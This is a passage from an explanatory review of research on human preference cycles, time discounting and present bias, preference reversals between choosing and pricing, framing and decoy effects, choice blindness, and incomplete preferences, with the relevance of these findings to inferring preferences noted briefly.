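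This can change the conclusion about the same person. Tversky's student passed the triangle test because a mixture at the edge of what the inequalities allow could produce similar choices by chance. Most mixtures could not produce such choices. Averaged over all mixtures, the student's choices are about ten times less probable under the mixture model than under a model with no restrictions, and roughly 14,000 times less probable than under the simple additive difference model.

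The table counts the people whose choices fitted best with a model that predicts violations:

| Study | People tested | Model breaks both conditions | Model breaks only weak stochastic transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky (1969) | 8, chosen from 18 | 3 | 3 |
| Montgomery (1977) | 5, chosen from 21 | 4 | 0 |
| Kalenscher and colleagues (2010) | 30 | 11 | 5 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues (2011) | 18 | 0 | 4 |
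| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) | 29 | 8 | 3 |

Tversky and Montgomery picked people who seemed likely to cycle, so the last three studies are a better guide to how common cycles are. In those studies, the best model for 19 of the 77 people (25%) violates both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. For another 12, it violates only weak stochastic transitivity, as Jim's adviser does.

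Ranyard and colleagues also checked whether people's other choices could predict cycles. Tversky and Montgomery had each used a pretest, and in two of the replications the same people had made choices in a separate part of the experiment. Based on these other choices, 29 people looked likely to cycle on the main lotteries, and the data for 20 of them strongly supported a model that breaks weak stochastic transitivity. This was true of only 5 of the 31 people who had not looked likely to cycle. Such a large difference is hard to explain by chance, although the prediction succeeded for only two of six people in the data from Regenwetter and colleagues.

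But a regular habit of changing one's mind, like the adviser's, would also show up in both parts of an experiment. So would a tendency to make more errors on some pairs than on others. The comparison includes transitive models with changing rankings and transitive models with errors, but none with both, so it does not rule out the combination that Birnbaum's method was built to detect.

### Why fast cycles are hard to blame on noise

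Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to separate preferences from noise by looking at how long people take to choose. People generally take longer and make more errors when they are nearly indifferent between two options than when they clearly prefer one. So if cycles were only errors, most of them should include at least one slow choice.

To turn this idea into a test, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues look at every possible deadline. The data reveal a preference for x over y if, for every time t,

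p(x,y) F(x,y)(t) ≥ p(y,x) F(y,x)(t),

where F(x,y)(t) is the share of x choices that the person makes within time t. In other words, however short the deadline, the person has chosen x at least as often as y by then.

To see why this works, let D be how strongly the person favours x at the moment of choice, negative if they favour y. If stronger feelings produce faster choices, then the person chooses x before the deadline when D is above some level d, set by the deadline, and chooses y before it when D is below −d. If x has been chosen at least as often as y by every deadline, then D is above d at least as often as it is below −d, for every d, so the average of D cannot be negative. When preferences are transitive, even if they change, this average is the difference between two average utilities, and such differences cannot form a cycle.

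The adviser's example shows how response times can expose a mixture of rankings. She ranks A one place above B on Mondays and Fridays, but B two places above A on Wednesdays. If a wider gap means a stronger preference, and stronger preferences produce faster choices, she should choose B less often than A but more quickly. Her choices and response times together would then reveal no preference for A over B, even though she usually chooses A.

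Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two earlier experiments with single-prize lotteries. Kalenscher and colleagues had recorded people's choices in a brain scanner and sorted the participants by their own intransitivity index. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that this index had no basis in a model of choice, and reclassified the participants using weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model. The response-time test doesn't use that index.

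| Average per person | Davis-Stober and colleagues (2015) | Kalenscher and colleagues (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 30 |
| Choices by each person | 960 | 200 |
| Possible cycles that break weak stochastic transitivity | 21% | 15% |
| Of these violations, the share in which every choice was fast | 54% | 90% |
| Of these violations, the share that the response-time test confirms | 19% | 40% |
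| Among possible cycles where the test reveals every preference, the share that are cyclic | 19% | 14% |

The table counts a choice as fast if the person's average time for that pair was below their median time for all pairs. The full test is much stricter and leaves most violations unconfirmed, so they may or may not be noise. Among possible cycles where the test revealed every preference, the share that were cyclic ranged across people from 2% to 40% in the larger experiment and from 0% to 50% in the smaller one.

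Alós-Ferrer and colleagues overstate the evidence when they call it conclusive. Their argument requires that stronger preferences always produce faster choices. If the adviser's speed were unrelated to distance, the test would only check which place she usually chose, and she would appear to have cyclic preferences.

The samples are also small. In one example of a confirmed cycle, the person made the three choices 65%, 90% and 60% of the time. With 20 choices per pair, 60% is 12 choices, and 20 coin tosses give at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time. Even so, the many fast cycles are evidence against hesitation as the main cause.

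### What happens when the display changes

Tversky expected people to cycle more often when the information is arranged feature by feature. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (Psychological Review, July 2026) supports this expectation in three experiments, including a preregistered replication. It reports violations of transitivity under the strict statistical method of Regenwetter and colleagues, but people's choices were transitive much more often when the display made it easier to judge each option as a whole. *Violations of choice transitivity depend on "within-attribute" vs. "within-alternative" processes* (2023), apparently an earlier version of the same research, reports that students broke transitivity more often when the display grouped the information by feature than when it grouped the same information by option.

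The researchers changed a possible cause of cycles and saw the rate of cycles change, which the reanalyses of Tversky's data could not do. The result also shows that a person doesn't have one fixed tendency to cycle.

*Holistic versus analytical processing preference transitivity* reports four experiments with consumer products. People chose more transitively after thinking of three people who would like each product than after thinking of three of its features. They also chose more transitively when the products were for the distant future than when they were for the near future.

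### How many people cycle

Cycles are rare on ordinary questions. In one study in *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared pairs of motives by importance and could also call them equal. About 60% never broke transitivity, and the average violation rate was 4%. There are 27 ways to answer the three comparisons among any three motives, and 14 of them break transitivity, so random answers would produce a rate of about 52%. A few careless answers could easily account for the 4% rate.

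Even gambles designed to produce cycles often fail to. In four studies, Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people showed the cycle predicted by the priority heuristic, a rule similar to Tversky's semiorder. *Risky decision making* (2016) tested a different explanation for cycles, that people notice one gamble is plainly better than another only when the comparison is simple. Using the true-and-error method, it found very few truly intransitive people, if any.

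The best-supported cycles come from lotteries like Tversky's, where each step offers a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize, and from some of Butler and Pogrebna's gambles. A reasonable estimate is that about a quarter of people cycle at least some of the time on these choices, though the rate ranged from zero to more than a third in the three unscreened studies that Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed. Most people who cycle do so only on some sets of options or in some sessions. Cycles made up about one in seven preference patterns in Birnbaum's experiment, and a similar share of the fully revealed cases in the brain-scanner data. Nearly all of this evidence comes from students or other volunteers choosing between gambles for small prizes, so we can infer little from it about how often people cycle over jobs, homes or moral questions.

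Researchers still disagree about whether these people have cyclic preferences or transitive ones that change and that they sometimes misreport. The effect of the display is evidence for cyclic preferences, because a feature-by-feature layout encourages the kind of comparison that should produce them. But that layout may also make the options harder to judge, which would increase errors and changes of mind. Recording response times and repeating each question within a session, under both layouts, would help distinguish these explanations.

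## How people weigh delayed rewards

Birnbaum's students seemed to change their rankings in no obvious direction. Waiting can also change preferences predictably. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 comes. This is a time reversal, a switch of preference between the same two dated rewards as both get closer.

A person's preferences can reverse over time even if their ranking on each day is consistent and contains no cycle. Whether people reverse in this way depends on how they weigh delay, which is hard to measure.

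### Three discount functions

A discount function d(t) gives the weight a person puts on a reward after a delay of t, with d(0) = 1. If the person values money in proportion to its amount, $100 after a delay of t is worth $100 × d(t) today. In the standard model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, each extra day of delay reduces the value by the same percentage. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out that this model condenses all the motives behind choices between earlier and later rewards into a single number, the discount rate.

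Researchers mostly use three functions:

| Discounting | Weight after a delay of t |
|---|---|
| Exponential | γᵗ |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt) |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 if t = 0, otherwise βδᵗ |

The quasi-hyperbolic function is exponential apart from β, which measures present bias. This β is unrelated to the β in Boltzmann rationality. If β is 0.9, moving a reward from today to any later date reduces its value by 10%, on top of the exponential discounting. If β is 1, there is no present bias.

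Take a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per day, which is steeper than most people's discounting but keeps the arithmetic simple:

| Choice | Value of $100 | Value of $110 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 today or $110 tomorrow | 100 | 110/1.2 = 91.7 |
| $100 in 5 days or $110 in 6 | 100/2 = 50 | 110/2.2 = 50 |
| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 | 100/7 = 14.3 | 110/7.2 = 15.3 |

If this person reapplies the same weights every day, they at first prefer the $110. They become indifferent on day 25, when the smaller reward is five days away, and prefer the $100 after that.

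A quasi-hyperbolic discounter switches to the smaller, earlier reward only when it becomes available immediately. With β = 0.9 and δ = 0.999, $110 tomorrow is worth $98.90 today, so the discounter prefers $100 today. If both rewards are in the future, β lowers their values by the same proportion, and the discounter prefers the $110. The function is convenient for experiments because all of the inconsistency comes from the difference between now and later.

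### Why exponential discounting never reverses

An exponential discounter choosing between $100 at time t and $110 one period later compares 100γᵗ with 110γᵗ⁺¹, where γ is the discount factor per period. Dividing both by γᵗ leaves 100 and 110γ, so the choice doesn't depend on how far away the first reward is. Someone who would choose the $110 a month in advance will still choose it on the day the $100 becomes available.

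In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) call a discount function temporally consistent if adding the same delay to every reward never changes which of two reward sequences has the higher discounted value. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz proved that only exponential discounting has this property.

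For an exponential discounter, the ratio of each day's weight to the previous day's is always γ. For the hyperbolic discounter above, it is 0.83 for tomorrow and 0.97 for day 31. Preferences reverse when the ratio of two rewards a day apart falls between these numbers, as it does for a reward of 100 and a later reward of 110, whose ratio is 0.91. The hyperbolic discounter prefers the smaller reward when it is available today, because 0.91 is more than 0.83, but prefers the larger one when the smaller is 30 days away, because 0.91 is less than 0.97. We can construct such a pair for any discount function whose ratio changes from day to day, which includes every function that isn't exponential.

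Reversals can also spoil plans that take several steps. In Skalse and Abate's example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits at the step after that are worth 30. Going home is worth 0. With weights of 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. After joining, exercise is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and the new member goes home. (People who foresee the switch may never join, as a later section discusses.)

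Strotz's result applies to people who weigh rewards by how far in the future they are. Someone who weighs rewards by calendar date can use any weights without ever reversing their preferences. For example, they could care half as much about anything that happens after their 70th birthday.

### How much people ask for waiting

In 1981, the economist Richard Thaler asked people to imagine that they had won $15 and could either take it now or wait for a larger sum. He asked how much they would need to receive later for the two to be equally attractive. The median answers were:

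| Wait | Amount needed | Implied yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20 | 345% |
| 1 year | $50 | 120% |
| 10 years | $100 | 19% |

The rates are continuously compounded, so the first is 12 × ln(20/15). An exponential discounter would give the same rate for every wait. The falling rates suggest a hyperbolic function instead.

Thaler also found that people discount small amounts more steeply than large ones, which economists call the magnitude effect. In another group, the median person wanted $60 in a year instead of $15 now, but only $4,000 in a year instead of $3,000 now, which are yearly rates of 139% and 29%. People also discount losses less than gains, which is called the sign effect. The median person would pay only $20 to put off a $15 fine for a year, a rate of 29%.

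No single discount function applied to dollar amounts can explain either effect. Neither effect produces time reversals by itself. A suitably curved utility function can account for some of the magnitude effect, because $60 may not feel four times as good as $15.

Thaler's groups were small and the money was hypothetical, but the patterns have held up well. In 2022, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues reported a study of 13,629 people in 61 countries, using local currencies and amounts adjusted to local standards. They found five anomalies at similar rates across the sample, and people with lower incomes did not differ significantly from the rest. The anomalies are therefore not peculiar to American students. The study is weaker evidence about their cause, because the money was again hypothetical.

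### Asking again when the day comes

The falling discount rates in Thaler's study are only indirect evidence that people's preferences reverse over time, because participants answered every question on the same day. A direct test has to offer people the same two rewards again later.

Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, ran two tests of hyperbolic discounting with money. People chose between a smaller, sooner amount and a larger, later one, first weeks ahead and then just before the sooner amount was due. If they discounted hyperbolically, more should have switched to the sooner amount than away from it. Instead, people switched about equally often in both directions.

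Some of these changes may come from impatience that varies from day to day. In *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, Wiegand measured the same people's discounting repeatedly and found that it varied systematically over fairly short periods. Two choices made a month apart can therefore conflict even if the person discounts exponentially both times, because the rate may have changed.

Money is also a poor test of impatience, because people need not spend it on the day they get it. Someone with savings can buy dinner tonight whether an experimenter pays them today or next month. Work is harder to shift between dates, so in *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) asked students to divide tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. Students assigned about 9% more work to the first date when they decided in advance than when they decided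 again on that date, just before starting. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β at 0.89 for effort and, in a companion study, 0.97 for money.

### How large present bias is

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. In a convex time budget, a person splits a sum of money or an amount of work between two dates, with interest on whatever they leave until later. By varying the dates and the interest rate, researchers can estimate β, δ and the curvature of the utility function together.

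About 77% of the estimates were below 1. The average β, allowing for several estimates from the same study, was:

| Studies | Estimates | Average β |
|---|---|---|
| All | 217 | 0.95 |
| Money | 193 | 0.98 |
| Effort | 24 | 0.88 |

(The averages leave out three estimates that would have had too much influence.) The average for money is not significantly different from 1.

Studies with less precise estimates tended to report stronger present bias. We would expect this if researchers were less likely to publish weak or contrary results. Imai and colleagues tried three corrections, which left the estimates for money close to 1. For effort, two of the methods gave 0.90 and 0.93, but the third gave 0.99, which is indistinguishable from no present bias. With only nine studies of effort, it is hard to say which method is right.

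These experiments may also understate present bias. Researchers often delay even the "immediate" payment slightly so that both payments involve the same trouble. *How Soon is Now?* describes an experiment with 494 people in Kenya that varied whether same-day payments arrived right after the session or at the close of business. Estimated β was about 0.9 when people got the money right away, and there was no clear present bias when they had to wait until the close of business. Across studies, Imai and colleagues also found stronger present bias when the money arrived by the end of the experiment than when it arrived later that day.

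Experimenters also tend to carry out only one of a participant's choices, picked at random, so each choice will probably have no effect. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and again just before the work began. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. If this holds in general, the many experiments that give each choice a one-in-twenty chance of taking effect understate how tempted people are to put off work.

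Present bias is small or absent in most studies of money, but probably real for unpleasant work and for money paid within minutes. Even a β of 0.9 would be a much weaker bias than Thaler's discount rates seem to imply. His median participant wanted a third more money to wait one month, so something other than present bias must explain most of that increase.

### Distrust of late payment

People may prefer money now because they doubt that the later payment will arrive. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) shows how this doubt can look like hyperbolic discounting. If the daily risk λ that the reward will disappear is constant, though, the chance that it survives for t days is exp(−λt), which is an exponential discount function.

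Now suppose the person doesn't know λ. They think that the risk could be high or low, and average the survival chances over all the possible values. If their beliefs follow a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for positive quantities, the average is

1/(1 + t/b)ᵃ,

where a and b describe the beliefs. With a = 1 and b = 5 days, this is exactly the function 1/(1 + 0.2t) in the earlier example. The expected risk starts at a/b, or 20% a day. By day 30, it has fallen to a/(b + 30), or about 3% a day, because a reward that has lasted a month is probably a safe one.

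This explains why someone might choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. It doesn't explain why they would switch to the $100 when day 30 comes. If both rewards are still available then, the person has learned that the risk is probably low. The chance that the $110 will still be available a day later is 7/7.2, or 97%, so its expected value is about $107 and the person waits. Strotz's result doesn't apply because this person weighs rewards by how long after the original offer they arrive, rather than how far away they are now.

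A simpler kind of distrust would look like present bias. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an experimenter will fail to make a future payment, regardless of its date, they will discount everything except cash in hand by 10%. Many researchers try to prevent this distrust by giving participants a business card and telling them to get in touch if a payment doesn't arrive. If distrust causes the apparent present bias, these precautions should bring β closer to 1. Imai and colleagues instead found lower β in studies that took them, although this result depended on which other study features they controlled for.

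### Similar dates and similar amounts

The economist Ariel Rubinstein proposed in 2003 that people may choose between earlier and later rewards by checking whether the options are similar, without discounting at all. Thirty days and 31 days seem about the same, so a person offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days compares the money and takes the $110. Today and tomorrow seem quite different, so the delay matters when the offer is $100 today or $110 tomorrow, and the person may take the $100.

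This rule produces a time reversal because the same two dates seem less alike when one of them is today. It also compares options feature by feature, like the rules in Tversky's experiments. In *A Probabilistic, Dynamic, and Attribute-Wise Model of Intertemporal Choice*, Dai and Busemeyer developed a related model in which people's attention moves between the money and the delay until one option has a large enough advantage. They recorded choices and decision times in three experiments and found that the effects of longer delays were hard to reconcile with ordinary discounting models.

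Similarity could account for many of the classic preference reversals, but the rule is hard to test unless researchers specify in advance which amounts and dates count as similar. Otherwise, the same answers can be explained by either a steep discount function or a loose threshold for similarity.

### Separating impatience from difficulty

Working out what $50 in seven years is worth today is difficult even for someone who knows exactly how impatient they are. People who struggle with it may give answers that depend too little on the length of the delay. If so, they will ask too much for short waits and too little for long ones, as Thaler's participants did.

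In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested this with a task that requires a similar calculation but no waiting. They asked 500 people to value payments at various delays, along with "atemporal mirrors" of those payments. The mirror of "$50 in 12 months" is "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking takes off 4%. Participants who won a bonus received the shrunken amount immediately, so impatience is irrelevant and the right answer is 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.60. Any other answer is a mistake that can lose the participant money.

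On the mirrors, people valued payments too low after a few shrinkings and too high after many, the same kind of error they seemed to make on the delays. To compare the two tasks, Enke and colleagues converted each answer into a yearly discount rate. This rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of real delay and by 4.8 points, or 86% as much, for every 12 extra shrinkings in the mirrors.

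Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic function to the mirror answers and got a β of 0.85. An analyst who didn't know the source of the data would have reported strong present bias, even though the task involved no delays.

The mirrors prove that difficulty alone can produce the hyperbolic pattern, but not that it does so when people think about real delays. Three further results suggest that it does:

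- People who undervalued a mirror also tended to undervalue the matching delayed payment, with a correlation of 0.34. This is about as high as the correlation between one person's answers to identical delay questions several months apart.
- In a separate group of 645 people, discounting was much closer to exponential when participants felt sure of their answers and gave the same answer twice. In these cases, the discount rate fell only a tenth as fast with longer delays as it did in the others.
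- Discounting became more hyperbolic when the researchers wrote the amounts or dates as sums, such as "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12" for $40, and set a time limit of 25 seconds.

Enke and colleagues conclude from the second result that mistakes cause at least 90% of the fall in discount rates. This conclusion is less secure than the evidence from the mirrors, because people who are sure of their answers may also differ in other ways, such as how often they deal with interest rates. The choices about money were also hypothetical, but the link between doubt and hyperbolic answers appeared again when 500 people chose between real food-delivery vouchers that became valid on different dates.

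Difficulty does not explain present bias itself. To measure it separately, Enke and colleagues delayed both dates by the same amount, for example from "now or in six months" to "in six months or in a year". The interval stays the same, so an error that depends on its length should affect both choices equally. The delay lowered people's yearly discount rates by about 3 to 4 percentage points, while the equivalent change in the mirrors raised the rates. People who doubted their answers did not show more present bias by this measure than others did.

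So the reliable finding that discount rates fall with longer waits mostly reflects how hard the questions are, at least for money, and the part that looks like real present bias is small. The comparison by Augenblick and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because their students divided the same kind of work between the same dates both times. But nobody has yet run mirrors for effort, and choices about work are not obviously easier than choices about money.

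### Cycles among dated rewards

A hyperbolic discounter may reverse a preference as time passes but cannot have a preference cycle on any one day, because d(t) gives each dated reward a single value. Nearly all discounting models rule out such cycles. In *Heterogeneity and Parsimony in Intertemporal Choice*, Regenwetter, Cavagnaro and colleagues (2018) list 28 transitive models that differ in how they value rewards, weight delays and combine the two.

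Cycles become possible if the discount rate depends on the gap between the two rewards being compared. Scholten and Read, in *Discounting by Intervals*, developed a model of this kind to account for evidence that people discount at a higher rate when the rewards are closer together. Suppose someone takes off 20% for any wait of six months but only 30% for a wait of a year, although two waits of six months would add up to 36%. They choose between these rewards:

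- A is $33 now.
- B is $41 in six months.
- C is $50 in a year.

This person prefers A to B, because $41 less 20% is $32.80. They prefer B to C, because $50 less 20% is $40. But they prefer C to A, because $50 less 30% is $35.

Enke and colleagues looked for this pattern by asking each person about the first half of a period, the second half and the whole. People discounted more over the two halves together than over the whole. The effect was as strong in the mirrors as with real delays, and it appeared only in people who doubted their answers. Enke and Graeber (2021) also linked such doubts to violations of transitivity. These cycles therefore seem to come from the same insensitivity to delay that makes discounting look hyperbolic.

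A threshold can also produce cycles. Roelofsma and Read (2000), in *Intransitive intertemporal choice*, proposed that some people use a version of Tversky's lexicographic semiorder, choosing the larger amount if the difference is big enough and the earlier date otherwise. Someone who ignores differences of up to $1 will take $10 in one week over $11 in two weeks, and $11 in two weeks over $12 in three. But the difference between $10 and $12 exceeds the threshold, so they will take $12 in three weeks over $10 in one. In their experiment, Roelofsma and Read found a pattern of cycles that exponential discounting with random error could not explain. The transitive choices seemed to come from people who always took the earlier reward or who discounted at a steady rate.

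Later tests with repeated choices have found less evidence of intransitivity, as they did for gambles. Regenwetter and colleagues tested 61 people on six sets of dated rewards and found no systematic violations of transitivity. They also cite a reanalysis of Roelofsma and Read's data in which the estimated choice rates satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. The psychologist Junyi Dai asked each person to make the same choices many times and found that violations were rare.

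*Thoughts on Analyses of Intransitive Intertemporal Preference* (Scholten, 2017) replies to Dai and defends a model that compares options feature by feature. Earlier evidence for that model came from people who made each choice only once, as in May's study, and their answers were often pooled. But rare violations of transitivity don't refute the model, because, like the semiorder, it predicts cycles only for rewards with the right spacing. Regenwetter and colleagues left the rules that allow cycles to a companion study with different rewards and different people. A decisive test would estimate each person's threshold from one set of dated rewards and use it to predict their cycles in another, as Birnbaum and Bahra did with gambles.

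## Why preferences are hard to write down as one function

People find it hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth today, and Enke and colleagues traced much of their apparent impatience to that difficulty. Pricing a gamble is also hard. Many people choose one gamble over another, then put a higher price on the one they rejected. If each gamble had a single value in the person's mind, choosing and pricing would produce the same ranking.

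Such choice-pricing reversals make it hard to write down a person's preferences as a single function. Another obstacle is that people may have no ranking for some pairs of options. Neuroscientists have also found that value signals in the brain change with the other options on offer.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired safer bets with long shots that had about the same average payout. One pair was:

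| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

First, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they later put a higher price on the safer bet only 6% of the time. Careless answers would not produce such lopsided reversals. The students also reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so they weren't reversing only when they were nearly indifferent.

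Nobody had played these bets for money, so Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the test with 14 students who did. They explained why stating an honest price was in the students' interest, and reminded each student of their earlier answers before asking for final ones. The students still reversed 56% of their choices of the safer bet and 11% of their choices of the long shot. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among visitors to a Las Vegas casino.

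In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott reported that preference reversals persisted under stricter controls and stronger incentives, which they had expected to reduce or eliminate the effect. Collins and James (2015) note that Grether and James Cox later made reversals less common.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safer bet's, more students priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prize had no effect on which bet they chose. The possible losses strongly affected choices but not prices.

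Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, proposed a more general explanation, that people give more weight to payoffs when they have to state a value in money. They found a similar reversal with delayed payments. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) also reports reversals with both risky and delayed payments. People usually chose the safer or earlier option, but on average put a higher money value on the riskier or later one.

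### Consistent answers that disagree with each other

Cyclic preferences could also produce these reversals. Suppose someone prefers the long shot to £10, £10 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. They would truthfully price the long shot above £10 and the safer bet below it, but still choose the safer bet over the long shot.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested this with 184 people. The safer bet was an 80% chance of £12, and the long shot was a 25% chance of £50. Each person chose between each bet and sure amounts from £4 to £11, four times per amount. From these choices, Loomes and Pogrebna estimated the sure amount that each person found as good as each bet. They also asked for this amount directly, four times per bet, using an on-screen slider and without mentioning buying or selling.

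| | Safer bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | £9.60 | £12.50 |
| Average value inferred from choices | £8.18 | £6.55 |
| Average value people stated | £8.87 | £18.32 |

Each person also chose directly between the two bets eight times. Loomes and Pogrebna found the usual reversal in 117 people when they compared these choices with the stated values, but in only 12 when they compared them with the values inferred from other choices. One person showed the opposite reversal in each comparison. So cyclic preferences explain few of the reversals.

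The most striking group is 85 people who chose the safer bet all eight times, although their typical stated value for the long shot was above £12, more than the safer bet could pay.

The people who stated a high value for this long shot also tended to state a high value for a similar one, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so their answers were not random. But the correlation between the stated value of a long shot and the value inferred from choices was only 0.17. Each method seems to produce a fairly steady set of values, and Loomes and Pogrebna decline to call either set the true one.

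### Owners, reference points and decoys

Ownership can also change the price people put on something. The students who imagined selling their bets priced the long shots $3.56 above the average payout. In another of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, students who imagined buying bets priced long shots 4 cents below it. The two groups saw different bets, so ownership may not explain the whole gap. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler ran a cleaner test in 1990 by giving mugs to some students at random. The owners typically wanted about twice as much to give up a mug as other students would pay for one.

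The usual explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. Suppose someone values gaining a mug at $3 but losing one at $6. They would choose $4 over a mug, but if they already owned the mug, they would refuse to sell it for $4. A function that assigns one fixed value to the mug and another to the money can't fit both decisions.

Wording can move the reference point too. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a gamble that might save everyone. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same programmes by the number of people who would die, most preferred the gamble.

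In *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, Composto, Duncan and colleagues review query theory, which attributes framing effects to attention and memory. According to the theory, someone who owns a mug may think first of reasons to keep it, and those reasons then crowd out reasons to sell. They add that there is no clear evidence that loss aversion comes from stronger emotional reactions to losses than to gains.

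The other options on offer can also affect a choice. Suppose a traveller is torn between a cheap hotel far from the centre and an expensive one close to it. Then a third hotel becomes available that is as close as the expensive one but costs even more. Hardly anyone will book the third hotel, but it makes the expensive one look better, and some people switch to it. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated this decoy effect in 1982.

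The Boltzmann model rules out decoy effects because the odds between two options depend only on their own scores. If travellers split evenly between the first two hotels before the decoy is added, and 4% then book the decoy, the first two should get 48% each. Under the model, no decoy could raise the expensive hotel's share above 50%. However, the effect may be less common than it once seemed. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it mostly disappeared unless the options were described in numbers.

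A function could describe all this behaviour if it also took the reference point, the other options and the form of the question as inputs. But it would then give the same mug several values, and an adviser who wanted to know whether a trade would leave someone better off would still have to choose one.

### Defending a choice one did not make

If people's choices and prices disagree, asking them for their reasons may not resolve the disagreement. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but on some trials they used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected one.

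Very few people noticed the switch. Most explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. One praised a smile after choosing a solemn-looking woman. According to the British Psychological Society, these explanations were as emotional, detailed and confident as explanations of real choices, and later interviews suggested that people weren't just too polite to mention the switch. Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness.

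Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* says that a separate panel had judged the paired faces equally attractive, so people may have had little reason to care which one they got. But the effect also occurs when the options are very different. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes a similar experiment with jam and tea, in which people noticed at most a third of the switches. They missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

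These experiments show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what someone wanted. An AI system that asked people to justify their choices might therefore learn reasons that played no part in those choices. The experiments do not show that the original choices were arbitrary, because the switch came after people had chosen.

### Whether a preference exists before the question

Many psychologists, including Slovic, concluded from results like these that people often construct a preference when asked for it. The question draws attention to some features of the options, and the person puts together an answer from whatever comes to mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this process in three stages. A person judges the options by separate standards, such as honesty or beauty, weighs these judgements against each other where possible, and then decides. On this view, the standards may outlast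 the preference constructed from them.

The main reply is that people do have stable preferences but report them imprecisely. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) points out that choosing between options and pricing them can then give different results even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the safer option but makes more mistakes when pricing than when choosing. Perhaps 80% will choose the safer option, while only 60% will price it higher.

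O'Donoghue and colleagues compared the percentage of people who chose the safer of two options with the percentage who valued it more highly, in 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones. Under their strictest general assumptions about people and errors, stable preferences require only that both percentages fall on the same side of 50%. In most of the experiments, more people chose the safer option than valued it more highly, but only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the newer ones differed significantly from what stable preferences allow.

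This test can miss real changes because it uses only group totals. The newer experiments also linked each person's choices to their valuations. This allowed a stronger test, which rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of questions. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of the sets and less cautious in the rest.

The stronger test assumes that preferences and errors both follow bell curves, so some of the rejections may come from that assumption. But imprecision is a poor explanation for the 85 people who always chose the safer bet and typically valued the long shot at more than £12, because unbiased errors would not skew so many of their answers the same way. Probably noise accounts for part of the disagreement, and the method of asking also changes how people weigh the options.

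### Options that resist ranking

Some questions about what a person prefers may have no answer, however carefully someone asks them, because the person's preferences are incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a pair of options that the person cannot rank, even as equals, a preferential gap. It is hard to show that such a gap isn't a tie.

Philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have used the small-improvement argument for this. In the earlier example, someone torn between political freedom and material security has no preference between staying (S) and emigrating (E). Now suppose emigrating comes with an extra $500 (E+). They prefer E+ to E, but the $500 doesn't settle whether to leave, so they still have no preference between E+ and S.

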